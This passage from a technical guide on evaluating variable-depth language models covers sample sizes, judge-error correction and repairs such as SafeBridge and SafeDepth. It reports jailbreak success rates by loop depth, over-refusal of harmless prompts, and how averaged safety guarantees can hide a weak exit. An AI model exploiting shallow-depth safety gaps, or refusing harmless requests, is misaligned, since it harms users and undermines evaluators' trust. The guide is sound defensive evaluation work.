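With no failures in $n$ independent prompts, the highest failure rate $u$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

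$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Ten clean answers therefore only show that the rate is below 26%. To show that it is below a chosen $u$, an evaluator needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-u)}$$

clean answers, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error. For $u$ = 1% and $\alpha$ = 5%, this gives 299, the figure that Kaur (2026) also reaches in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A quick approximation is $u \approx 3/n$.

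An evaluator who publishes a separate upper limit on the failure rate at each of four depths may want 95% confidence that all four limits hold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk by four, which raises the requirement from 299 to 437 clean answers per depth. A single pass-or-fail verdict needs no correction if the model passes only when every depth is clean, because a depth with a 1% failure rate has only a 5% chance of producing 299 clean answers.

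Allowing no failures often rejects good models, though. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% at each depth has a 74% chance of passing at one depth, but only a 30% chance of passing at all four. Allowing one failure in 473 prompts gives the same 95% assurance at each depth, and the good model then passes at all four 71% of the time. The evaluator has to choose the rule before seeing the results.

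Small strata also need a different kind of error bar. The usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors (the standard error is the typical size of the sampling error). With no failures this interval has zero width, and with one failure in ten it runs from −9% to 29%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The Wilson interval for one failure in ten is 2% to 40%. The paper also reports that even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

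### Dividing the prompts between depths

As before, $w_d$ is the share of inputs at depth $d$. If $\hat p_d$ is the observed failure rate there and $n_d$ the number of prompts tested, the overall rate and its variance are

$$\hat R = \sum_d w_d\,\hat p_d, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat R) = \sum_d \frac{w_d^2\,p_d(1-p_d)}{n_d}$$

The variance formula assumes that each depth is tested on different prompts. The weights matter whenever the sample doesn't follow the depth mix. With the mix and forced-depth rates used below, the weighted rate is 6.8%, but pooling equal numbers of answers from each depth without weights would give 23%.

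The allocation that minimises the variance of $\hat R$ for a fixed number of prompts is called Neyman allocation. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Minimising $\sum_d a_d/n_d$ with a fixed total gives $n_d \propto \sqrt{a_d}$, so here

$$n_d \propto w_d\sqrt{p_d(1-p_d)}$$

A depth gets more prompts if it handles more inputs or if its failure rate is closer to one half.

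The next table divides 2,000 prompts in four ways. It uses the earlier benchmark mix of 2%, 8%, 30% and 60% for one to four loops, and the rates Azizi and colleagues measured on Ouro-1.4B-Thinking (0.622, 0.205, 0.054 and 0.038). Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Allocation | Prompts at 1, 2, 3 and 4 loops | Error, overall rate | Error, 1 loop | Error, 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the mix | 40, 160, 600, 1,200 | 0.52 | 7.7 | 0.55 |
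| Neyman | 86, 288, 604, 1,022 | 0.50 | 5.2 | 0.60 |
| At least 300 per depth, rest by Neyman | 300, 300, 520, 880 | 0.53 | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| Equal | 500, 500, 500, 500 | 0.61 | 2.2 | 0.86 |

Neyman allocation minimises the error in the overall average, but it assigns few prompts to the one-loop stratum because a depth with 2% of the inputs hardly affects that average. Setting a minimum of 300 prompts per depth raises the overall error only 0.03 points above the lowest possible and nearly halves the error at one loop. Evaluators should therefore set the minimum first and optimise the allocation of only the remaining prompts.

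If the score covers only coherent answers, the minimum has to be a number of coherent answers rather than prompts. About 38% of this model's one-loop answers passed Azizi and colleagues' filter, so getting 300 scored answers would take about 800 prompts.

Neyman allocation also requires the failure rates, which the evaluator doesn't know yet, and estimating them from a small pilot is risky. Four loops handles 60% of inputs, but a pilot of ten prompts at that depth has a 68% chance of showing no failures, and the formula would then give that depth no further prompts. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) found that allocations based directly on sparse pilots could be more than ten times worse than the ideal. The paper's method chooses each new prompt's stratum using variances drawn at random from their plausible values, so a stratum with little data still gets sampled. On a test with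 yes-or-no outcomes, it stayed within about 15% of the ideal. Setting a minimum number of prompts per depth is a simpler way to protect against the same problem.

Shallow answers take less computation to generate, so the same budget can cover more prompts in the rare stratum. Morikawa and colleagues note that if each answer at depth $d$ takes computation $c_d$, the best allocation divides each depth's share by $\sqrt{c_d}$. If computation is proportional to the number of loops, the total used for the Neyman row in the table would cover 158 one-loop prompts instead of 86, with slightly fewer at four loops.

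### Filling a thin stratum

Forcing the depth takes the least compute to get 300 prompts at one loop, but the failure rate it measures may differ from the rate for prompts where the model chooses to exit after one loop. To estimate the latter, the evaluator can run a large pool of prompts with the exit rule switched on and keep those that exit after one loop. If 2% do, finding 300 takes about 15,000 prompts. If prompts are grouped by the depth of their opening tokens, the evaluator can stop after ten tokens per prompt, and only the prompts kept need a full answer and a judge. Editing prompts until they exit after one loop is faster, but it gives the failure rate of edited prompts, which is mainly relevant to attacks on the exit rule.

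A third method is to oversample prompts that look likely to reach the rare depth, then weight each prompt by one divided by its chance of selection. The weighted result estimates the same rate as the unedited search. Suppose a predictor that needs little compute flags 10% of the pool, and the flagged prompts include three quarters of those that reach one loop. The evaluator runs every flagged prompt and a random tenth of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, about 82 reach one loop, compared with 20 without the predictor. But the few from the unflagged group each have ten times the weight of the rest, so the 82 are only about as informative as 32 equally weighted prompts.

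Such weights can cancel the benefit. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model to predict which questions would be most informative about a larger one. When they gave each question its own weight, the estimates were no better than with random sampling. Using the same kind of prediction to form strata, and sampling at random within them, saved 22.9% of the labels on average. Their tests measured accuracy, but the advice to form a few groups with a predictor and avoid very small selection chances also applies to safety.

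### Comparing depths on the same prompts

The four samples in the allocation table could contain different prompts. Running the same prompts at two depths is a better way to find out whether one is worse than the other. The comparison then depends only on the prompts whose outcome changes. If $b$ prompts get harmful help only at the first depth and $c$ only at the second, McNemar's exact test gives the probability that $b + c$ tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly.

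Ouro-2.6B-Thinking gave harmful help on 14 of 260 prompts at two loops and on 9 at four. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that got harmful help only at two loops, and $c$ the number that got it only at four. If the 14 prompts include all 9, then $b = 5$ and $c = 0$, and the p-value is 0.06. If the two groups don't overlap, then $b = 14$ and $c = 9$, and the p-value is 0.40. The difference could be due to chance in either case. With other totals, the conclusion may depend on the overlap, so evaluators should publish $b$ and $c$ as well as the two rates.

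Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of prompts needed to detect a difference $\delta$. In terms of the shares $\pi_b$ and $\pi_c$ of prompts that change in each direction, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, it is

$$N \approx \frac{7.85\,(\pi_b + \pi_c - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 3.5% to 5.5% takes about 385 prompts if every prompt that fails at the safer depth also fails at the other, and about 1,680 if failures at the two depths are unrelated. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that unpaired tests typically needed 2.15 times as many prompts as paired ones. The saving from pairing could be larger between two depths of one model, since they share all their weights, but that needs checking. Kotawala also warns that multiplying the output of some popular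 sample-size calculators by one minus the correlation gives only half the required number.

Reusing the same prompts at every depth can make the overall rate less precise. An unusually easy set lowers the rates at all depths together, so the errors no longer average out. In the example above, running the same 500 prompts at all four depths raises the standard error of the overall rate from 0.61 points to as much as 0.87. An evaluator who mainly wants the average should therefore use different prompts at each depth. Reusing prompts is better for comparing depths, which is usually more important when deciding which depths to allow on safety grounds.

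Four depths give six pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level raises the chance of at least one false alarm above 5%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset, also made several comparisons, between three prompts run on the same documents. It used Cochran's Q, a single test of whether any of the conditions differ, and McNemar tests with the Holm correction for each pair. For six pairs, Holm's method sorts the six p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. With p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4, the first three count as differences, and the method stops at the fourth because 0.02 is above 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. If the only question is whether any other depth is worse than the one in the original safety test, there are three comparisons and the correction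 is milder.

### Related prompts and repeated answers

All of these sample sizes assume independent prompts. Safety tests often contain several versions of the same request, such as paraphrases, translations or attack templates, and a model that refuses one version is more likely to refuse the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects the standard error by adding the products of deviations within each group of related prompts:

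$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{i \neq j \in g}(s_i - \bar s)(s_j - \bar s)}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, $\bar s$ is the average, and $g$ runs over the groups. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the simple one. If 500 prompts consist of five versions of each of 100 requests, and outcomes for the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 prompts give about as much precision as 167 independent ones.

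The correction doesn't work when there are no failures, because every deviation is then zero. A cautious alternative is to count requests rather than prompts. With 100 requests in three versions each and no failures, the evaluator can say that fewer than 3% of such requests would fail in any version. Treating the 300 prompts as independent would suggest a limit of 1%. To estimate differences between depths, an evaluator could adapt the method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. The evaluator would resample whole requests and keep each one's results at every depth together.

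Repeated answers to one prompt are related too. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of 20 answers for only 92.5% of prompts. Repeats make the result for each prompt more reliable, but they don't make the set of prompts more representative. If $V$ is the variance between prompts, $\sigma^2$ the average variance between answers to one prompt, and $K$ the number of answers per prompt, Miller's formula gives

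$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{V + \sigma^2/K}{n}$$

With a fixed total of $nK$ answers, this is smallest at $K = 1$. New prompts are therefore a better use of computation than repeated answers to the same prompt, unless suitable prompts are scarce, as they can be at a depth that is rarely chosen. If the deployed model samples its answers, Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes what the test measures.

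### The worst observed depth

Reporting the highest failure rate observed at any depth tends to exaggerate the danger. Suppose the true rate is 5% at all four depths and the evaluator tests 100 different prompts at each. The highest of the four observed rates will average about 7.2%, because it comes from the depth where chance raised the rate most. With 500 prompts per depth, it will average about 6%. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains the same bias in experiments that select the best of several treatments.

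The lowest observed rate has the opposite bias, which is worse for safety. In the example with 100 prompts per depth, it averages about 2.8%, so an operator who picks the safest-looking depth will expect little more than half the true rate. Both biases are larger when each depth has few prompts, since a depth with ten prompts often has the highest or lowest rate by luck. The evaluator should test the selected depth again on new prompts and report the second result. If no new prompts are available, simultaneous intervals for all depths at least show how uncertain the choice is.

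### Judge errors that vary with depth

Adding more prompts doesn't correct judge errors, such as labelling incoherent one-loop text as harmful help. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, all the answers that the judge labelled as harmful help at four loops were coherent, but only 42% of those at one loop were.

Let $q_1$ be the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags and $q_0$ the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. If $\hat p$ is the share flagged, the Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true rate as

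$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose 5% of answers are harmful at both two and four loops. The judge catches 90% of harmful answers at either depth, but wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers at four loops and 10% at two, where the text is more muddled. The measured rates are then 6.4% at four loops and 14% at two. Correcting each depth with its own error rates gives 5% for both. Correcting both with the four-loop error rates gives 5% at four loops and 13.6% at two, so the false difference grows from 7.6 points to 8.6.

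Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme real case when comparing two models on biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$ for each model and the difference in $J$ between them. For a variable-depth model, this means reporting $J$ for each depth.

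People have to label some answers to establish the error rates, and a handful of labels isn't enough. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tried the correction on one group with a specificity estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Even 100 labels may be too few. In the two-loop example, estimating $q_0$ from 100 harmless answers adds a standard error of about 3.6 points to the corrected rate, compared with about 1.9 points from testing only 500 prompts. Adding human labels would then help more than adding prompts.

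When harmful answers are fairly rare, it may be simpler to have people read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. If the judge flags 14% of the answers to 500 prompts, people read those 70 answers plus the sample. The sample should be larger at depths where the judge is less reliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that varying the share of human reviews saves the most work when the judge's quality differs widely between strata.

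### Failures too rare to count

For some kinds of harm, even a failure rate of 0.1% is unacceptable, and showing that the rate is lower takes 2,995 clean answers per depth. A smaller test provides little evidence. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely when the failure rate is 0.1% as when it is 0.05%. Stronger attacks can help if they succeed much more often on unsafe models than on safe ones. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on safe ones, one failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers are for distinguishing a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% one. An attack that works equally well on both kinds of model provides no evidence about whether a model is safe.

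Another approach uses the fact that a prompt can have a small chance of drawing a harmful answer even if it hasn't done so yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this chance, $p$, for each test prompt and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. If $Q(n)$ is the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$ they expect a straight line:

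$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extends the line to a much larger number of prompts. When it was used to forecast the risk over 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts depend heavily on the ten highest-scoring prompts and assume that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

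An evaluator could fit a separate line at each depth, since the prompts with the highest risk may differ between depths. For a fixed harmful sentence, computing $p$ takes one pass through the model and no generated text, as in Azizi and colleagues' comparison of complying and refusing sentences. But that comparison missed the rise in harmful answers from Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, so at least some forecasts should use sampled answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sample with less computation. The method repeatedly shifts sampling toward unfinished answers that look likely to become harmful, and uses weights to correct the estimate.

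### Models with hundreds of paths

Testing at least 300 prompts per stratum is practical for four loop counts but not for every path through a layer-skipping model. FlexiDepth can skip any of 16 layers, which gives 65,536 possible paths for a single token. Even for only 200 paths, showing jointly that each has a failure rate below 1% would take 826 answers per path without a failure, or about 165,000 in total.

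The evaluator first has to merge paths into groups that are likely to behave alike, for example by whether the model skipped a sensitive layer during prefill. Where groups remain small, a common technique is to pull each group's rate towards the overall rate:

$$\tilde p_g = \frac{n_g\,\hat p_g + m\,\hat R}{n_g + m}$$

The constant $m$ sets how strongly each group's estimate is pulled toward the overall rate. With an overall rate of 7% and $m = 20$, a group with no failures in five prompts gets an estimate of 5.6%, and one with three failures in five gets 17.6%. Regression models can estimate these rates more precisely by using what the groups have in common. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations, though these were groups of people rather than paths through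 a model.

Pulling estimates together reduces the average error but can hide one dangerous path, so the adjusted rates should guide further testing and not serve as proof of safety. *evalci* (2026) offers both the Benjamini–Hochberg and Holm corrections. Benjamini–Hochberg is more suitable for this first screen because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, while Holm's is designed to prevent any false alarm. The evaluator can then force the model down each flagged path on at least 300 new prompts.

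## Checking that a repair works at every depth

If a developer finds an unsafe depth during testing, they can change how the model runs or retrain it. Either repair can make one depth safer but another less safe, or reduce harmful answers but make the model refuse harmless requests.

### A minimum depth

The simplest repair is to stop the model from exiting before a minimum depth. FlexiDepth already does this, since every token runs the first 16 of its 32 layers. It still gave harmful answers to 41.67% of WildJailbreak prompts, so requiring even half the layers may not be enough.

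Setting a minimum depth also limits how much computation the operator can save. If Ouro-1.4B-Thinking always runs at least three loops, its harmful compliance on plain requests should stay near 5%, but the operator can skip at most a quarter of the loops. In Wang and colleagues' optimised attacks on Ouro-1.4B, three and four loops were the two worst depths, so a minimum of three would send all traffic to them. The evaluator should therefore test the depths that the minimum still allows under attack, and check in the depth log that no token falls below the minimum during prefill or decoding.

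### More loops for requests flagged as harmful

An operator could run most requests at two loops and give four to any request that a detector flags as harmful. Azizi and colleagues simulated an idealised version of this on saved answers. Their router knows for certain which prompts are harmful, and picks one depth for those and another for the harmless ones, within a limit on the average number of loops. The table gives the refusal gap for Ouro-1.4B, before any filtering of broken text:

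| Average loops allowed | Depth assigned blindly | Depth by true label | Depth by known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.323 | 0.434 | 0.873 |
| 2.0 | 0.534 | 0.534 | 0.896 |
| 2.5 | 0.605 | 0.554 | 0.896 |
| 3.0 | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.896 |
| 4.0 | 0.712 | 0.727 | 0.896 |

Knowing whether a prompt is labeled harmful hardly helps. Assigning depth by that label can even do worse than blind assignment, which may split the prompts between two depths to use up the whole allowance. The last column shows the results for an oracle that is given the depth that works for each prompt. Azizi and colleagues conclude that the right depth depends on the individual prompt, so a router that only predicts harmfulness can't recover the lost safety.

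That conclusion is probably too strong, because 260 of the 460 test prompts are harmful. Giving the harmful prompts four loops and the harmless ones two averages 3.13 loops per prompt, which is over the limit in every row but the last. If only 1% of real requests were harmful, the same rule would average 2.02 loops. Based on the filtered refusal rates in the loop-count sweep, its refusal gap would be 0.887 − 0.151 = 0.736, compared with 0.565 for running everything at two loops and 0.737 for running everything at four. With a perfect detector and mostly harmless traffic, this repair would recover almost all of the lost refusal gap.

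The oracle's figures are too optimistic. The oracle succeeds if any of four answers is right, so some of its success is luck that no router could predict.

Real detectors miss some harmful requests, especially disguised ones. The evaluator should run the detector and the model together and report harmful compliance separately for flagged and missed requests. Running four loops on a flagged attack could also make a harmful answer more likely, since the optimised attacks succeeded more often at four loops than at two. An operator with a very reliable detector could refuse the flagged requests instead.

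### Exit thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A developer may say that the exit threshold comes with a proof. The usual method, called risk control, starts with a loss for each answer, for example 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one. It tries many thresholds $\lambda$ on a set of calibration examples and keeps those for which the data rule out an average loss above a limit $\varepsilon$. For the chosen threshold $\hat\lambda$, the guarantee is

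$$\Pr\big[R(\hat\lambda) \leq \varepsilon\big] \geq 1 - \delta, \qquad R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[\text{loss at threshold } \lambda]$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the calibration examples were misleading.

*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applied this to prompts that contain wrong examples or misleading passages. Such material harmed the answer mostly in the later layers, so stopping early protected it. The loss compares the early-exit answer with the answer the same model gives without the added material, and the model uses the latter if no layer reaches the required confidence. The average loss stayed below the chosen limit on all nine tasks. Exits were allowed only in the second half of the network, because earlier layers often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

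The guarantee covers only an average, so it can hold despite several kinds of serious failure. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and the model helps with 30% of those. The average over all requests is 0.3%, which is within a limit of 1%. Calibrating on harmful requests alone fixes this problem, but if the loss is only 0 or 1, a vague scam email and a working weapon design still count equally.

Good results can also cancel bad ones, because Wynn and colleagues' loss is negative when the added material improves an answer. If 10% of answers improve (a loss of −1) and 5% get worse (a loss of +1), the average is −0.05 and the threshold passes. Setting negative losses to zero raises the average to 0.05 and makes the test stricter. Even then, Wynn and colleagues found that the loss on prompts with wrong examples could exceed the limit when they had calibrated on a mixture of right and wrong ones.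 They also warn that the method gives no strong guarantee for specific worst-case prompts, and they leave rare, high-stakes failures to future work. The proof assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, which is false when an attacker chooses the prompts.

An average over all exits can hide a bad exit as well. For image classifiers, *SAFE-KD* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each exit to limit the error among the inputs that leave there. But according to *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* (2024), a useful guarantee for each exact stopping time is impossible without unrealistic assumptions. Its method instead limits the average loss among all inputs that stop at or before each time. Suppose a developer used this method to limit harmful help. If 40% of harmful requests stopped at two loops with a failure rate of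 1%, and 5% stopped at three loops with a failure rate of 20%, the combined rate up to three loops would be 3.1%. This would pass a 5% limit despite the 20% failure rate at three loops. An evaluator given a per-exit guarantee should check whether the calibration data for each exit contained only the inputs that reach it. Including easy inputs that leave earlier would make a later exit look safer than it is.

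Well-calibrated confidence doesn't solve the problem either. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a network can fail badly on a group of inputs even if the confidence at every exit is accurate on average. The proof uses log-loss, a score that depends on the probability the model gives to the correct answer. When only the model's top answer counts, accurate confidence does limit errors. But confidence in the next word doesn't measure whether the answer is harmful, so the evaluator still has to test harmful compliance at each exit.

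### Safety training at randomly chosen loops

Azizi and colleagues also retrained Ouro-1.4B with the same kind of small added weights they had used on Huginn. Half of the 2,400 training examples pair a harmful prompt with a refusal. The rest are 600 general instructions and 600 maths problems with worked solutions, which keep the model from learning to answer everything in one line.

The experiment compared three ways of training on the same data. Final-loop training, the standard method, corrects only the output of the fourth and last loop. Gate-weighted training corrects a mixture of all four loops' outputs, weighted by how likely the gate is to stop at each loop. Random-loop training picks one loop at random for each example and corrects the output there.

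| Training | Loops | Harmful compliance | Refusals, harmless | Refusal gap | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.270 | 0.400 | 0.264 | 0.433 |
| | 2 | 0.236 | 0.151 | 0.565 | 0.700 |
| | 4 | 0.079 | 0.150 | 0.737 | 0.783 |
| Final-loop | 1 | 0.009 | 0.865 | 0.118 | 0.317 |
| | 2 | 0.012 | 0.449 | 0.539 | 0.617 |
| | 4 | 0.004 | 0.236 | 0.741 | 0.800 |
| Gate-weighted | 1 | 0.009 | 0.926 | 0.066 | 0.317 |
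| | 2 | 0.012 | 0.373 | 0.612 | 0.675 |
| | 4 | 0.012 | 0.236 | 0.737 | 0.842 |
| Random-loop | 1 | 0.008 | 0.585 | 0.399 | 0.300 |
| | 2 | 0.012 | 0.275 | 0.701 | 0.667 |
| | 4 | 0.015 | 0.176 | 0.797 | 0.783 |

All three methods nearly eliminate harmful compliance at every depth, so an evaluator who ran only harmful prompts would see little difference between them. But at one loop, the model with final-loop training achieves this by refusing 86.5% of harmless prompts. With random-loop training it refuses 58.5%, which is much better but still too many for most purposes. Random-loop training is more practical at two loops, where it reduces harmful compliance from 23.6% to 1.2% and increases refusals of harmless prompts from 15.1% to 27.5%.

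The filter for broken text may exaggerate the over-refusal. Elsewhere, Azizi and colleagues give one-loop refusal rates of 0.495 after random-loop training and 0.465 for the original model, probably counting all 200 harmless prompts. By that count, the training raises over-refusal at one loop only slightly. They also added 700 harmless training examples. The refusal rate fell to 0.465 when the added prompts looked alarming and to 0.425 when they were ordinary, so the subject of the extra examples doesn't seem to matter much.

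Maths accuracy at four loops stayed at 0.783 after random-loop training, but accuracy at one loop fell from 0.433 to 0.300. Four-loop accuracy averaged 0.750 over three training runs with different random seeds, so there may also be a small loss at full depth, though this is hard to tell with only 120 problems.

The main result holds across seeds. At one loop, the refusal gap ranged from 0.371 to 0.520 with random-loop training and from 0.024 to 0.118 with final-loop training. The paper's limitations section still describes a single training run per method, which contradicts these results. The random-loop results span about 0.15, so a difference of 0.1 between two repairs with one run each would be weak evidence that one is better.

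The two methods compare differently under jailbreak attacks. Azizi and colleagues tested both with two jailbreak templates absent from the training data. With the amoral-character template, the highest rate of harmful compliance at any depth was 0.721 for the original model, 0.233 after random-loop training and 0.155 after final-loop training. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance, since each rate comes from at most 100 answers. At full depth under this template, the model refused 37.6% of harmless prompts after random-loop training and 53.8% after final-loop training. No one seems to have run optimised attacks on these retrained models.

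On Huginn, random-loop training kept harmful compliance at or below 0.040 at every tested depth from 1 to 32 loops. But the refusal gap at one loop was only 0.003, so the model refused harmful and harmless requests about equally often. The gap rose to 0.119 at two loops and 0.379 at four. A developer could truthfully advertise the low harmful compliance without mentioning that the model is of little use at the shallowest depths.

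### SafeBridge

Wang and colleagues designed SafeBridge to protect Ouro against attacks. Because the loops share their weights, training that changes one also changes the others. For loops two, three and four, SafeBridge adds a small set of separate parameters that rescale and shift each layer's output. It also feeds the internal state after loop two directly into later loops, because loop two was relatively safe in earlier tests.

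The training data consist of pairs of answers with a safety label on each answer. One part of the loss makes safe answers more likely and unsafe ones less likely. Another penalises the model when a later loop handles the same answer less safely than the loop before. To keep one weak loop from hiding in an average, SafeBridge also uses a smooth maximum of the losses $w_d$ over the three loops:

$$\text{SM}(w) = \tau \ln\Big(\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{d=2}^{4} e^{w_d/\tau}\Big), \qquad \tau = 0.1$$

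If three loops have losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, training on their average, 0.4, gives each loop the same weight. Training on their smooth maximum, 0.69, puts over 99% of the weight on the loop with the loss of 0.8.

Overall attack success on Ouro-1.4B fell from 50.44% to 4.56%. The results by depth are much less even:

| Loops | Harmful, plain requests | Attack success | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard |
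|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.96% | 12.07% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 0.30% | 0.98% | 51.6% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 0.00% | 1.05% | 20.8% | 22.8% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 4.16% | 6.0% | 14.1% |

SafeBridge doesn't train loop one directly, and almost all of the remaining harm on plain requests occurs there. A developer could block that depth, but at two loops the model refuses half of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 7.6% for the original model. Most of this over-refusal comes from an earlier training stage, after which the rate was 62.8%. The model does fairly well on all four measures only at four loops, so this version of SafeBridge seems better suited to repairing a fixed-depth model than one with adjustable depth.

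The attack success rates may be too low, because Wang and colleagues tested SafeBridge with prompts they had built against the original model. They measured maths, knowledge and coding performance only at four loops, where SafeBridge matched or beat the original, so its effect on performance at other depths is unknown.

### Why spreading the training over loops helped in only one study

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler repair, LoopDPO, which averages the loss of DPO (training on pairs of better and worse answers) over all four loops. It didn't improve on ordinary DPO. Overall attack success on Ouro-1.4B was 21.89% with LoopDPO and 21.06% with DPO. This seems to contradict the success of random-loop training, because picking a loop at random gives every loop the same weight on average:

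$$\mathbb{E}_k[\ell_k] = \tfrac{1}{4}(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3 + \ell_4)$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the loss at loop $k$. The difference must therefore have another cause, and the most obvious candidate is what the teams measured. In Azizi and colleagues' experiment, spreading the training reduced refusals of harmless prompts and left harmful compliance unchanged. Wang and colleagues do not report over-refusal results for LoopDPO, so it may have had the same benefit unnoticed.

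The training signal probably matters too. Azizi and colleagues trained on explicit refusals, whereas in 44% of LoopDPO's 73,907 preference pairs both answers are unsafe, so the model learns to prefer one unsafe answer to another. Only 15% of the pairs contain one safe and one unsafe answer.

Results at one loop support this explanation. LoopDPO trains that loop directly, yet the model still gave harmful answers to 33.3% of plain requests at that depth, compared with 33.9% after DPO. SafeDPO drops the pairs with two unsafe answers and ranks safety above helpfulness. It trains only the last loop, but it lowered the one-loop rate to 17.2%. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of SafeBridge's loss that uses the safety labels, average attack success on JailbreakBench rose from 4.40% to 20.83%, a larger increase than any other removal caused.

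A better signal at the last loop was not enough to stop attacks, which still succeeded 20.85% of the time overall against the SafeDPO model. The studies also started from different checkpoints and trained different numbers of weights. Applying SafeDPO's loss at random loops, then measuring both attack success and over-refusal, would better separate these explanations.

### SafeDepth

SafeDepth repairs a layer-skipping model by retraining its router, with the original Llama weights frozen. When the model gives a harmful answer, Li and Harris switch one layer between skipping and running for the whole prompt and generate the answer again. If the new answer is safe, they repeat the search token by token within that layer. The router then learns to prefer the changes that worked. Harmless requests serve as controls, so that the router doesn't learn to cause refusals.

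The last column below shows how much of the safety that FlexiDepth had lost, relative to the full-depth model, SafeDepth recovers:

| Harmful answers | Full depth | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | 3.77% | 11.95% | 5.72% | 76% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% | 25.25% | 65% |
| JailbreakBench with attacks | 4.50% | 41.00% | 21.00% | 55% |
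| WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% | 30.21% | 34% |

SafeDepth is safer than FlexiDepth, but under attack it is still far less safe than the full-depth model. On WildJailbreak, harmful answers fell from 40 to 29 out of 96. That drop could be chance on its own, but the rate fell on every harmful set. Comparing SafeDepth only with FlexiDepth would make the repair look better than it is, so the evaluator should always include the full-depth model.

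Over-refusal on XSTest also fell, from 12.0% to 4.0%. But SafeDepth does worse on general knowledge, scoring 58.79% on MMLU, compared with 65.52% for FlexiDepth and 66.95% for the full-depth model. Its GSM8K score is slightly above FlexiDepth's, but Li and Harris used GSM8K's training problems to train the router. A task that was absent from training is a fairer test of how much a repair reduces a model's other abilities.

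### The retest

A full retest runs the original and repaired models side by side:

1. Run every depth that the operator can select, including those the repair didn't train, and then the exit rule at its deployed threshold. For a layer-skipping model, run the repaired router and the full-depth model.
2. Use harmful and harmless prompts in the same style, and set limits for harmful compliance and over-refusal before seeing the results. Each depth has to meet both.
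3. Measure task ability at every depth, with at least one task that the developer didn't train on.
4. Attack the repaired model with templates that were absent from training, and run the optimised attacks again from scratch at each depth.
5. Ask the developer for at least three training runs with different seeds, and report the range. Users get only one of these models, so that one needs the complete test.

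With Azizi and colleagues' 460 prompts, four loop counts and three seeds, the plain part of the retest takes 5,520 answers from the repaired models and 1,840 from the original. The new attack searches will probably take far more computation. If the budget is too small to run them at every depth, the operator can block the untested depths.

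## What a safety report should state, and how to judge one

Readers of a safety report can't decide whether to rely on a single refusal rate without knowing which depths it covers. Azizi and colleagues argue that safety evaluations of looped models should "report a curve over depth". Readers also need to know who can change the depth and how often real inputs run at each depth.

### What to include

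| Item | What the report should state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of depth | Who sets it, the default, the permitted range, the exit rule and its threshold | The results cover only the depths that the evaluator tested |
| Depth mix | The share of inputs at each depth, on the benchmark and in live traffic | The same model can have a very different overall rate under another mix |
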